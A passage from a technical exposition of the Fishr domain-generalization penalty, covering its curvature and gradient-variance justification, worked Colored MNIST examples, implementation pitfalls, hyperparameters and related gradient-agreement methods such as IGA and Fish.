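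$$\varepsilon\,\max_i\frac{\lambda_i^B}{\lambda_i^A}.$$

Suppose that one weight has curvature 0.1 in A and 10 in B, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The weight can move by $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, before A's loss rises by 0.01, but the same move raises B's loss by $\tfrac12\times10\times0.2=1.0$, a hundred times as much. This ratio would arise, for instance, if the feature behind the weight were ten times as strong in B as in A, because curvature in the head grows with the square of the feature. The feature could still have the same relation to the label in both domains.

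Parascandolo and colleagues also give an upper bound on the score that compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the two curvatures. These means are far apart when the curvatures are very different. The published bound, $2\varepsilon$ times the squared ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean, is too low. In this example the means are 5.05 and 1, so the published bound is 0.51, but the score is 1.0. Their proof drops a square root, and restoring it changes the factor to $4\varepsilon$ and the bound to 1.02.

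### From curvature to gradient variance

Computing Hessians during training takes a lot of computation, so Ramé and colleagues use gradient variances instead. Their justification relies on two other matrices, the Fisher information matrix and the empirical Fisher. The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the per-sample gradient with itself when labels are drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. The empirical Fisher is the same average with the actual labels, and its diagonal is the uncentred gradient variance.

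In a two-label head, where the gradient of weight $w_j$ is $(p-y)x_j$, these quantities are easy to write down. If label 1 comes up with the predicted probability $p$, the mean squared gradient for a given input is

$$p(1-p)^2x_j^2+(1-p)\,p^2x_j^2=p(1-p)\,x_j^2 .$$

Averaged over inputs, this is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. It is also the diagonal entry of the Hessian, because differentiating $(p-y)x_j$ once more with respect to $w_j$ gives $p(1-p)x_j^2$. The empirical Fisher has $(p-y)^2x_j^2$ instead. For the colour-only model of Colored MNIST, the figures are:

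| Quantity at the colour weight | 90% domain | 80% domain | Both domains pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Fisher information | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Empirical Fisher (uncentred variance) | 0.0925 | 0.1625 | 0.1275 |
| Centred variance | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | 0.1275 |

All four quantities agree on the pooled data, as the theory predicts. Within each domain, however, the Fisher information differs from the empirical Fisher. The two are equal when the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies. The model's 85% confidence is right for the pooled data but too low for one domain and too high for the other.

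That mismatch is a sign of the spurious feature. The curvature at the colour weight is the same in both domains, so a method that compared this curvature would not detect the feature. The gradient variance differs between the domains because it fails to approximate the curvature. In this model, the variance gap is therefore useful because the approximation fails, even though the theory behind it assumes that the approximation holds.

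*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) makes the general objection that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one only at a minimum, with a model that can represent the true label probabilities and enough data to find them. The approximation can fail even when accuracy is high. In the paper's logistic regression examples, it worked for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and failed for misspecified models with at least 85%. A large network can be flexible enough, but it then tends to fit almost every training example, so the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher go to nearly zero while the Hessian generally does not. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both shrink, but at different rates. If a model gives 99% to every correct label, the squared error, which enters the empirical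 Fisher, is 0.0001, while $p(1-p)$, which enters the Hessian, is 0.0099, about a hundred times as large.

Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher wherever one needs curvature. Estimating it takes no more computation than estimating the empirical Fisher, since one can draw a single label per example from the model's predictions. Following this advice would hurt Fishr on Colored MNIST, because with labels drawn from the model, the gradient variance at the colour weight would be 0.1275 in both domains and the penalty on that weight would be zero.

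*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) proves that the squared distance between any two of the Hessian, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher is at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the true and the predicted label probabilities. This divergence divides each squared error in probability by the predicted probability, so one confident mistake can dominate it even if the average loss is low. For the colour weight, the theorem limits the difference between the Fisher and the empirical Fisher to 0.039 in each training domain, and the actual difference is 0.035.

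Thomas and colleagues also give a case in which more data does not help. If a model estimates the mean of some numbers by minimizing half the squared error, the curvature is 1 whatever the numbers are, while the gradient variance at the minimum equals the variance of the numbers. Two domains with the same mean but different variances would therefore have the same curvature and different gradient variances.

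Thomas and colleagues found that in trained networks the matrices were closely aligned but differed in scale. Ramé and colleagues cite this finding to support their approximation, and acknowledge that the step lacks a full theoretical justification. A difference in scale would be harmless if it were the same in every domain, but in the table the uncentred variance is 0.73 times the curvature in one domain and 1.27 times in the other.

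More recent measurements show that the relation isn't proportional even within a single dataset. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the covariance of the gradients. They found that in fully connected layers, the gradient variance along a direction grows as a power of the curvature in that direction. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error loss and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. Equal variances could still imply equal curvatures, but only if the power law's exponent and constant were the same in every domain, and their experiments did not compare domains.

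Two smaller steps remain. The centred variance equals the uncentred one only where the mean gradient is zero, and Fishr keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, on the grounds that Hessians are mostly diagonal late in training. When Ramé and colleagues matched the full covariance in the head, test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 69.1%, against 69.5% with the diagonal, so little seems to be lost in practice. The omission matters more for the Hessian. If the head receives both shape and colour, its Hessian differs between the two domains only off the diagonal. The difference arises because shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of the images in one domain and 65% in the other. It is 0.013 for the colour-only model and 0.019 for the shape-only model, so even the full Hessian would rank the two models the wrong way round.

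Even if variance equalled curvature exactly, Fishr would not minimize the score directly, because the score's curvature term depends on ratios and Fishr's penalty depends on squared differences. Curvatures of 0.001 and 0.1 raise the score as much as curvatures of 0.1 and 10, since the ratio is the same, but they add ten thousand times less to the penalty. The penalty is therefore weakest in flat directions, where a small absolute difference can produce a very large ratio.

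### The measurements on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network trained with ERM on Colored MNIST. They computed the cosine similarity between the diagonal of the Hessian and the gradient variances, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. In both training domains, the similarity was above 0.9999 for the weights in the head and above 0.996 for all the weights.

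These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a cosine ignores scale. The cosine for the colour weight and bias of the colour-only model is also above 0.9999 in both domains, yet the variances in one domain are almost 1.8 times those in the other, while the curvatures are the same in both. Curvature and variance both contain the squared feature $x_j^2$, which gives them a similar pattern across the weights almost regardless of the model's errors.

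A second measurement compares the two training domains directly. The table gives the squared gaps at the end of training, with Fishr applied to all the weights:

| Squared gap between the training domains | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.000041 |
| Average losses | 0.010 | 0.0000038 |
| Diagonals of the Hessians | 0.29 | 0.00027 |

Fishr penalizes the first gap, so we would expect it to fall, and the changes in the other two are more informative. The loss gap shrank by a factor of about 2,600 and the Hessian gap by about 1,100. Flattening the whole surface would also close the Hessian gap, but Ramé and colleagues report that the curvature stayed high under Fishr, while the two domains' Hessians became similar in both size and direction. Under ERM, the surface became flatter but the Hessian gap kept growing.

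The three gaps closed together, which is consistent with Proposition 1. But they would also do so if the network stopped using colour, because a model that receives only shape has the same loss, gradient variance and curvature in both domains. The measurement doesn't show whether matching the Hessians had any effect of its own.

### A bound on transfer, and what each method aligns

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, offer a different argument for matching Hessians, one that does not require them to be diagonal. They consider all classifier heads whose loss in a source domain $S$ is within $\delta_S$ of the minimum. The transfer measure $T$ is the largest amount by which the excess loss of such a head in a target domain exceeds its excess loss in $S$. If it is small, every head that is nearly optimal in the source is nearly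 optimal in the target too. Their theorem is

$$T\le\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\lVert H_T-H_S\rVert+o(\delta^2),$$

where $\delta$ is the largest distance such a head can have from the minimum, the norm is the largest curvature difference in any direction, and the last term is negligible for small $\delta$. The proof requires both losses to have the same minimum and a curvature of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction.

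The paper gives the radius as $\delta=2\delta_S/\mu$, but its proof yields the square root. A curvature of at least $\mu$ means that $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\delta_S$, so $\delta=\sqrt{2\delta_S/\mu}$ and the bound becomes

$$T\le\frac{\delta_S}{\mu}\,\lVert H_T-H_S\rVert+o(\delta_S).$$

The correction matters in the earlier example, which has curvatures 0.1 and 10 and an allowance of 0.01. The target loss can rise by 1.0 while the source loss rises by 0.01, so $T$ is 0.99. The corrected bound is $(0.01/0.1)\times9.9=0.99$, which equals $T$. The printed radius gives 0.198, which is less than $T$, so that bound fails. Dividing by $\mu$ also restores the sensitivity to flat directions that a plain difference of Hessians lacks.

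Hemati and colleagues consider the assumptions mild because the loss of a linear head with cross-entropy is convex, but convexity alone does not guarantee a positive $\mu$. When a softmax turns the outputs for several labels into probabilities, adding the same number to every label's bias changes no prediction. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and $\mu$ cannot be positive without a penalty on large weights. The theorem also compares a training domain with the target, which is unavailable. Hemati and colleagues instead match the training domains with one another, but equal Hessians in three hospitals do not guarantee the same Hessian in a fourth.

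Their more lasting contribution may be a list of what each method aligns in the head. CORAL, an older method, matches the means and covariances of the features and ignores the labels. Fish is the gradient-matching method of Shi and colleagues. In the notation for two labels:

| Method | Quantities it aligns across domains | Do they depend on the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | loss | yes |
| CORAL | $x_j$ and $x_jx_k$ | no |
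| IGA (2020) and Fish | $p-y$ and $(p-y)x_j$ | yes |
| Fishr | $(p-y)^2$ and $(p-y)^2x_j^2$ | yes |
| Hessian alone | $p(1-p)$, $p(1-p)x_j$ and $p(1-p)x_jx_k$ | no |
| Hessian and mean gradient | all those of IGA and of the Hessian | yes |

The final row describes the two methods that Hemati and colleagues propose. One matches the product of the Hessian and the gradient. The other, which they name after Hutchinson's estimator, uses random vectors of +1s and −1s to estimate the diagonal of the Hessian. Both also match the mean gradients.

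Their experiments with parts of the Hutchinson method switched off separate the effects of matching Hessians and matching gradients, which the Fishr measurements did not. On Colored MNIST, matching the Hessian diagonals alone gave 9.8% accuracy in the test domain, which is what a model scores by following colour. Matching the mean gradients alone gave 69.3%, and matching both gave 74.0%. Hemati and colleagues suspect that the penalty weight, borrowed from IRM, did not suit the Hessian term. The formulas suggest a more basic reason, since the head's curvature contains no labels and so cannot directly reflect how reliable colour is.

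The result was different on PACS, which has diversity shift, with sketches as the unseen domain. Hessian matching alone reached 79.4%, gradient matching alone 77.0% and the combination 81.4%. The comparison covers only one test domain and doesn't include ERM, but it fits the idea that curvature reflects how strongly features respond in each domain, which is useful against diversity shift but not against a spurious colour.

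Hemati and colleagues also object that gradients go to zero as training converges, so aligning them stops helping, while Hessians can remain nonzero. This is true of mean gradients, but it is true of gradient variances only if the network fits every training example. In the shape-only model, for example, the variance is still 0.1875 at convergence because of the flipped labels. The objection also applies to one of their own methods, which uses the product of Hessian and gradient, because that product goes to zero when the gradient does. On Colored MNIST, the Hessian gap under that method stopped shrinking after about step 300.

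### A minimum in every domain at once

Proposition 1 and the transfer theorem both assume that the same weights minimize the loss in every domain, which is usually false when it matters most. ERM guarantees only that the domain mean gradients average to zero. Adding a penalty removes even that guarantee, because training then stops where the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the loss.

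A spurious feature violates the assumption almost by definition. For the colour-only model, the best colour weight is 2.20 in the 90% domain and 1.39 in the 80% domain, and ERM gives 1.73. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, Proposition 1 gives an inconsistency score of 0.19, made up of a 0.17 difference in loss and a curvature term of 0.02, since the curvatures are equal. The exact score is 0.33. Raising the weight from 1.73 first lowers the loss in the 90% domain and then raises it, so the weight can reach 3.13 before that loss has changed by more than 0.02. Meanwhile, the loss in the 80% domain rises from 0.51 to 0.67. The proposition's score leaves out most of this rise because it omits the gradients, which have opposite signs in the two domains.

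The assumption still doesn't fully hold if the network learns to rely on shape, because an unused colour weight has a nonzero mean gradient while colour remains among the features. A network that fits every training example perfectly would satisfy the assumption, but its gradient variances would be zero in every domain, so matching them would have no effect.

The link between gradient variance and prediction error in the head requires none of these assumptions. It holds at any weights and explains why Fishr reacts to colour, which the Hessian argument doesn't explain. It is therefore the sounder justification for the penalty, although it implies only that errors will match across the training domains.

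Ramé and colleagues also give an argument about the course of training, which doesn't depend on convergence. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table whose entry for each pair of examples measures how similarly the network's outputs for the two respond to changes in the weights. In extremely wide networks this table stays fixed during training, and its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors determine which patterns the network learns first and how fast. If the kernels of two domains had similar leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors, the network would learn the same patterns in both at the same speed, and would be less likely to pick up a shortcut from one domain early on. Kernels for different images can't be compared entry by entry, so Ramé and colleagues instead match the domains' Fisher matrices, which have the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernels and one row per weight. They again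 do this through the gradient variance, so this argument also relies on the weak link between the true and the empirical Fisher. Moreover, matching the diagonals of two matrices equalizes only the sum of their eigenvalues, so one domain could still have a dominant pattern that the other lacks.

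## Training a model with the Fishr penalty

To train with Fishr, one adds its penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,F(\theta).$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much training prioritizes matching gradient variances across domains over lowering the training loss, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM. Training updates all the network's weights $\theta$, but Ramé and colleagues compute $F$ only from the gradients with respect to the classifier head's weights.

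### One training step

The method needs three settings besides the usual ones: the penalty weight $\lambda$, a smoothing factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a number of warm-up steps. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ labelled examples from every training domain.
2. Pass the batches through the extractor and the head, and compute each domain's average loss.
3. Compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the weights of the head.
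4. For each domain and each of these weights, compute the variance $\hat v_e$ of the per-sample gradients.
5. Update the domain's moving average, $m_e\leftarrow\gamma\,m_e+(1-\gamma)\,\hat v_e$, treating the old value of $m_e$ as a constant.
6. Divide each $m_e$ by $1-\gamma$ and compute the penalty from the results.
7. During the warm-up, use only the average loss as the objective. Afterwards, add $\lambda$ times the penalty.
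8. Clear any stored gradients, run one backward pass from the objective through the whole network, and update all the weights.

The moving averages keep running during the warm-up, so they are ready when the penalty starts. They can be deleted after training, and the finished model predicts exactly as an ERM model does.

### Getting the per-sample gradients

Standard software sums the per-sample gradients before a user can read them. Running the network separately on each image would recover them, but slowly. *BackPACK* (Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig, 2019) presents an extension of PyTorch that saves them during an ordinary backward pass, and the official Fishr code from Ramé and colleagues uses it.

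Saving one gradient per image takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of weights. For 96 images and the 14,343 weights of the PACS head, that comes to 5.5 megabytes. For the whole PACS network, it would take more than 7.5 gigabytes.

With a linear head, one can also compute the variance directly. Let $X_e$ hold the features of domain $e$'s batch, one row per image, with an extra column of ones for the bias. Let $\Delta_e$ hold the errors $p_k-y_k$, with one column per label. If the squares apply to each entry separately,

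$$\hat v_e=\frac1n\,(\Delta_e^2)^{\top}X_e^2-\Big(\frac1n\,\Delta_e^{\top}X_e\Big)^2 .$$

This computation takes two matrix products and never stores a per-sample gradient. Dangel and colleagues use similar shortcuts to compute variances in other types of layers.

Two programming faults can spoil the last step without stopping the program. The first arises because PyTorch, by default, keeps no record of how a computed gradient depends on the weights, so a penalty built from such gradients has a value but no effect on training. Lightrun's *IGA implementation*, a copy of a discussion from May 2021, describes this fault in DomainBed, the benchmark software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their paper. The code for Koyama and Yamaguchi's penalty lacked the option `create_graph`, which keeps the record, so changing the penalty weight had no effect. The programmer who had written the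 code replied that it had once reached about 60% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, which had seemed good enough. Running the backward pass on the penalty alone reveals the fault, because PyTorch reports an error if the record is missing.

The other fault comes from leftover gradients. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to Penalize Norm of End-to-End Jacobian*, a contributor warns that computing a penalty's gradients with `backward` also adds them to the gradients used in the next update. The Fishr code in DomainLab, an independent library for domain generalization, has this fault. It runs `backward` on each domain's loss to get the variances, then runs it again on the full objective without clearing the first gradients. For a plain classifier, each update then includes the loss gradient twice and the penalty gradient once, which halves the effective penalty weight. The direct formula avoids both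 faults, as long as the program doesn't detach the errors or the features from the record.

### How the penalty reaches the feature extractor

A gradient in the head depends on the features, and the features depend on every layer below. In a two-label head, the squared gradient of weight $w_j$ on one example is $(p-y)^2x_j^2$, and its derivative with respect to the feature is

$$2(p-y)^2x_j+2(p-y)\,p(1-p)\,w_j\,x_j^2 .$$

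The first term arises because the feature is a factor of the gradient, and the second because the feature changes the prediction. The backward pass propagates both to the extractor. If $w_j$ is zero, the second term disappears but the first remains, so the penalty can change a feature that has no effect on the predictions.

The unused colour weight of the shape-only model is such a case. Its centred variances are 0.098 and 0.137 in the two domains. If the extractor multiplies the strength of colour by $s$, both variances scale by $s^2$, and this weight's part of the penalty becomes $0.00039\,s^4$. Halving the strength of colour cuts that part to a sixteenth, so training will tend to weaken colour in the features.

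However, the pressure weakens as colour fades, because the slope of $s^4$ is proportional to $s^3$. When colour is at a tenth of its original strength, the pressure is a thousandth of what it was, so a faint trace of colour can survive. The head could still amplify that trace with a large weight. The errors would then depend on colour again, and the gradient variances of the bias would differ between domains even if the feature was very faint.

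### The choice of layer

The strongest evidence for using only the head comes from matching mean gradients on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. Ramé and colleagues obtained 56.9% accuracy when they matched the means over the whole network and 67.2% when they matched them only in the head. ERM, which has no penalty, reaches about 66.5%. These results are indirect evidence about matching variances, but several of the likely reasons for the difference between the whole network and the head apply to both means and variances.

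One problem with penalizing the whole network is noise, which grows with the number of weights. On OfficeHome, the whole network has more than a hundred times as many weights as its head. Another problem is that lower layers respond to edges and textures, which differ between a drawing and a photograph even when the model handles both equally well. A penalty on those layers would push the network to treat images that look different as though they looked alike.

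Batch normalization complicates the penalty because it rescales each feature using the other images in the batch, so the loss on one image depends on the others. Dangel and colleagues point out that the variance of individual gradients is then no longer meaningful. Computing gradients only in the head does not remove this dependence, because the features still come from layers that use batch normalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remove it in their benchmark by freezing the batch normalization layers.

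In a small network, the penalty can cover all the weights. Ramé and colleagues applied Fishr this way on Colored MNIST and still made the two domains' gradient variances similar. DomainLab also applies it to all the weights, regardless of network size. Hemati and colleagues restricted their own method to the head because the Hessians of a whole network are hard to compute.

### Means, variances or both

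On OfficeHome, matching the variances in the head gave 67.8% or 68.2% accuracy, depending on how Ramé and colleagues selected the hyperparameters. Matching the means gave 67.2%. A gain of at most one percentage point on one dataset is a weak reason to prefer variances.

The worked example gives a clearer contrast. The table compares the colour-only and shape-only models when the head receives both features, with penalties summed over the two weights and the bias:

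| Quantity matched | Colour-only model | Shape-only model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradients ($B$) | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 2.0 |
| Centred variances ($F$) | 0.0034 | 0.0004 | 8.7 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.0062 | 0.0018 | 3.5 |

Both penalties favour the shape-only model, but the variances separate the two models far better. Adding the means with equal weight dilutes the contrast. The means can still reveal differences that the variances miss, because squaring removes the sign of an error. If a model predicts a label too often in one domain and too rarely in another, by the same amount, the gradient means for the bias have opposite signs, while the variances can be equal. Both quantities come from the same gradients, so matching both takes almost no extra computation, but it adds a second penalty weight to tune.

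Centring the variance matters from the first training step. An untrained model gives each label a probability of about 50%, so every colour-weight gradient is −0.5 or +0.5. The uncentred variance is then 0.25 in both domains, while the centred variance is 0.09 in the 90% domain and 0.16 in the 80% domain, the same as in the trained colour-only model. A centred penalty can therefore detect that colour is unstable before the model relies on it, but an uncentred penalty cannot if colour has its own feature.

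In the instructions for the official code, Ramé and colleagues describe `fishr_offdiagonal` as the version without centring and `fishr_notcentered` as the version with the full covariance matrix. Judging by the names, these descriptions are swapped, so anyone using the code to test this choice may want to check which variant they are running.

### The penalty weight and the moving average

On DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues use a default $\lambda$ of 1,000 and search between 10 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. Colored MNIST shows why a usable value can be hard to find. Suppose the head can receive colour and shape as separate features, and compare three models. The last column is the amount that sampling noise adds to the penalty, on average, with 32 images per domain and no moving average:

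| Model | Average loss | Exact penalty | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution, using colour and shape | 0.354 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| Shape only, with colour removed from the features | 0.562 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Always predicts 50% | 0.693 | 0 | under 0.0001 |

If the penalty were exact, the shape-only model would have a lower objective than the ERM solution for any $\lambda$ above about 106. The constant model would never be the best of the three, because it has the same penalty as the shape-only model and a higher loss.

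Noise changes this. The constant model has almost none because all its errors are the same size, while the shape-only model has more because it makes small errors on most images and large ones on the rest. With single batches of 32, the shape-only model beats both the ERM solution and the constant model only if $\lambda$ is between about 87 and 93. Below that range it loses to the ERM solution, which uses colour, and above it to the constant model, which has learned nothing.

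With the default $\gamma$ of 0.95, the moving average of the gradient variance has the same random error as a variance averaged over 39 separate batches. The true colour gap is 0.07, and the moving average reduces the standard error of its estimate from 0.06 to just under 0.01.

The noise also biases the updates much less. Noise biases them only when the same random error affects both the measured gap and the direction in which the current batch would change that gap. The current batch makes up only 5% of the average, so the last column of the table effectively shrinks to a twentieth of its size. If $\lambda$ multiplies a penalty on the scale of the table, the shape-only model is then the best of the three for any $\lambda$ between about 105 and 1,900.

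Ramé and colleagues found that the moving average raised accuracy on the domain with reversed colours from 34.0% to 58.9%. This was the largest effect of any single choice in the method, but accuracy was still well below the 75% achievable from shape alone.

Their version includes the division by $1-\gamma$ in step 6. Without it, the penalty would barely respond to the current batch, because the batch enters $m_e$ with a weight of only $1-\gamma$ and the older terms are constants. The division restores that weight to 1 and turns the average into a discounted sum:

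$$\frac{m_e}{1-\gamma}=\hat v_e+\gamma\,\hat v_e^{\,\text{previous}}+\gamma^2\,\hat v_e^{\,\text{one before}}+\dots$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, the sum settles at 20 times the typical variance, which also makes the gap between domains 20 times as large. The penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is then about 20 times as large as it would be if the penalty were computed from single batches with the same $\lambda$. Ramé and colleagues search $\gamma$ between 0.90 and 0.99, over which this factor rises from 10 to 100. Keeping the penalty equally strong when $\gamma$ changes therefore requires changing $\lambda$ in proportion to $1-\gamma$. Part of the gain from 34.0% to 58.9% may come from the stronger penalty, unless the search over $\lambda$ compensated for it.

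A higher $\gamma$ also makes the average respond more slowly to changes in the network. At $\gamma = 0.95$, half of the average's weight is on the last 14 batches, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, half is on the last 69. If the features change quickly, the older variances no longer reflect the current network.

The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on whether a program sums or averages the penalty and the loss, so a value from one program can be useless in another. DomainLab sums the squared differences over the weights, which makes the penalty for the PACS head 14,343 times larger than averaging would. It also sums the loss over images and domains. With 32 images from each of three domains, this makes the loss 96 times the average, before the double counting described above.

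### The warm-up

Ramé and colleagues train without the penalty for 1,500 steps by default, so that the network first learns features that predict the label. Early in training, a feature often mixes useful and spurious information, and the easiest way to reduce a strong penalty is to weaken the whole mixture, including the useful part. After this warm-up, the network already uses the useful features to predict the label, so weakening them raises the loss.

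A warm-up can also be too long, because once a large network has fitted almost every training example, little gradient variance is left to match. The search range for the warm-up is 0 to 5,000 steps, and a standard DomainBed run lasts about 5,000, so some runs in the search are almost pure ERM. This makes it easier for Fishr to at least match ERM when the selection method can recognize the better runs.

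For the original Colored MNIST experiment, Ramé and colleagues took all their hyperparameters from the IRM code. The penalty weight jumps from 1 to about 91,000 at step 190 of 501, and the program then divides the whole objective by that weight to keep the updates from becoming too large. The DomainBed version instead restarts the Adam optimizer when the penalty begins, because Adam scales each step by the size of recent gradients and a sudden jump would leave it with the wrong scale.

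### Memory and time

With the penalty limited to the head, Fishr takes little more computation than ERM. Ramé and colleagues measured the increases on PACS and on DomainNet, a much larger collection with six visual styles. The last row of the table follows from the number of weights, at four bytes per entry:

| | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 7 | 345 |
| Weights in the head | 14,343 | 706,905 |
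| Extra memory compared with ERM | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Extra training time compared with ERM | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Size of one full covariance matrix | 0.8 GB | 2.0 TB |

DomainNet needs more memory because the model's head has a set of weights for each of the dataset's 345 labels. With 32 images from each of five training domains, the stored per-sample gradients take up about 450 megabytes. The direct formula would avoid most of that memory use.

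A full covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights. On DomainNet, storing the matrices for the five training domains would take ten terabytes, far more than a graphics processor can hold. For a single batch, the matrices don't have to be stored, because the squared distance between two of them can be computed from dot products between per-sample gradients. The moving average makes this impractical because it would need either the matrices or the stored gradients of many earlier batches. The full matrix gave no improvement on Colored MNIST, so there is little reason to try it at this scale.

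### What to log during training

Most faults are hard to see in the total objective, because a falling loss can offset a rising penalty. It is better to record each domain's loss, each domain's average gradient variance and the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$, starting with the first step of the warm-up. The sizes of the loss gradient and the penalty gradient are also worth recording. They show the balance between the two terms better than the values of the loss and penalty do, because dividing by $1-\gamma$ makes the penalty's value 400 times larger at $\gamma=0.95$ but its gradient only 20 times larger.

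If the penalty is already near zero before it is switched on, the variances and the loss together usually show why. When both are tiny, the network has fitted the training data, and a shorter warm-up may help. When the variances are tiny but the loss is not, the likely cause is scaling. If the program averages the loss over the batch, each per-sample gradient, in the convention of Dangel and colleagues, is divided by the batch size. For 96 images in one pass, this divides the variances by about 9,200 and the penalty by about 85 million. Summing the loss instead of averaging it fixes this. The scaling can be checked on the bias, whose uncentred gradient variance for a label must equal the mean squared error of the probabilities predicted for that label.

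Rounding can also erase a small penalty. DomainLab computes the variance between domains as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. If two domains have variances near 0.1 that differ by 0.00001, the true result is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The logged penalty may then be zero or even negative, although a squared distance can't be negative. Subtracting the mean before squaring avoids the problem.

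If the penalty outweighs the loss, the penalty drops sharply soon after it starts, the loss jumps, and accuracy falls towards chance on the training domains as well. The loss then stays near the value for giving every label equal probability, 0.69 for two labels and 1.95 for the seven in PACS. The features often shrink too. A lower $\lambda$ or a longer warm-up may prevent this. Some rise in the loss is expected, though. On Colored MNIST, it rises from 0.354 to 0.562 when the model stops using colour.

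Noise is harder to spot, because a noisy penalty can have a plausible size and even decline during training. To test for it, one can pool the batches from all domains, split the images at random into artificial domains of the same size, and recompute the penalty with separate moving averages. Any gap between these artificial domains is due to chance. For the colour weight of the colour-only model, single batches of 32 give an average squared gap of about 0.0085 between the real domains and 0.0039 between artificial ones. With $\gamma=0.95$, the gaps are about 0.005 and 0.0001, before the division by $1-\gamma$. If the real and artificial penalties are about the same size, larger batches or a higher $\gamma$ would reduce the noise, whereas a higher $\lambda$ would amplify it as much as the signal.

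## Selecting updates and weights by gradient agreement

Fishr compares how gradients scatter within each domain. Most related methods compare the domain mean gradients instead, and use their agreement to decide which updates to apply or which weights to train. Suppose a model trains on three domains, and two of its weights have these mean gradients:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Mean | Between-domain variance |
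|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| Weight 2 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

ERM uses only the mean gradient, so it lowers both weights by the same amount. Lowering weight 1 reduces the loss in all three domains, but lowering weight 2 increases it in domain 2. An agreement-based method treats the two weights differently because the sign disagreement on weight 2 may come from a spurious feature.

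### Agreement as part of the objective

In the example, weight 2 contributes about 130 times as much as weight 1 to the between-domain variance $B$. IGA (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) penalizes $B$. Like the Fishr penalty, the IGA penalty can in principle remove a spurious feature from the extractor rather than only slow down how fast it is learned.

Koyama and Yamaguchi also worked out when an invariant feature gives the best predictor, meaning the one with the lowest loss in its worst domain. Their main requirement, the controllability condition, is that for every domain that could occur, a modified version could also occur in which the invariant feature captures everything the input reveals about the label. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version could be a studio with the same wind and lighting but a green screen behind the dog. For Colored MNIST, it would be a domain in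 which colour matches the label half the time. If colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in every possible domain, the condition would fail, and colour would be the better choice, since its worst accuracy would be 80% and that of shape 75%. They add a second condition, that all invariant features are functions of a single invariant feature, so that the best predictor can be found by searching for the invariant feature with the most information about the label.

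They also derive an approximate upper bound, the average loss plus a multiple of $B$, on the loss in any new domain whose distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions. The coefficients must add up to 1 but may be negative, down to $-\eta$, and the multiple grows with $\eta$. The test domain of Colored MNIST is such a sum: 8 times the 80% domain minus 7 times the 90% domain. The bound therefore covers it only if $\eta$ is at least 7, and the approximation may be inaccurate that far from the training domains.

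The best evidence that IGA finds invariant features comes from an extended Colored MNIST with a blue channel that is either on or off. The blue channel determines whether the link between shape and label holds or reverses. A model that uses only shape can reach at most 25% accuracy in its worst domain, while one that combines shape with the blue channel can reach 75%. IGA reached 59.4%, which requires using the blue channel, compared with 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM. The results were weaker on a set of small linear problems. On one problem with five training domains, IGA had a test error of 0.36 and ERM 0.37, although 0.01 was possible.

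Fish, the method of Shi and colleagues, rewards agreement directly. It subtracts from the loss a multiple $\gamma$ of the average inner product between domain gradients. This quantity is closely related to $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|(|\mathcal E|-1)}\sum_{e\neq e'}\bar g_e\cdot\bar g_{e'}=\lVert\bar g\rVert^2-\frac{B}{|\mathcal E|-1}.$$

The average inner product is 0.20 for weight 1 and 0.09 for weight 2. Unlike IGA, Fish also rewards a large average gradient, and this reward works against convergence. At an ERM solution, where $\bar g$ is zero, the average inner product is negative unless every domain's gradient is zero.

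Shi and colleagues consider this an advantage. If the same weights minimize the loss in every training domain, $B$ is zero there and IGA accepts them, even if they rely on a spurious feature. But the argument has a gap, because Fish would also stay at those weights. When every domain's gradient is zero, the slope of the inner product is zero too. Fish moves away only if it starts slightly off those weights and $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the rise in the loss.

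Maximizing the inner product directly takes second derivatives, which Fish avoids by training on one domain after another. It copies the model, takes one small step on a batch from each domain in random order, and moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy. The second step starts from weights that the first step has already changed. With two domains and step size $\alpha$, the copy therefore moves, on average over the two orders, by about

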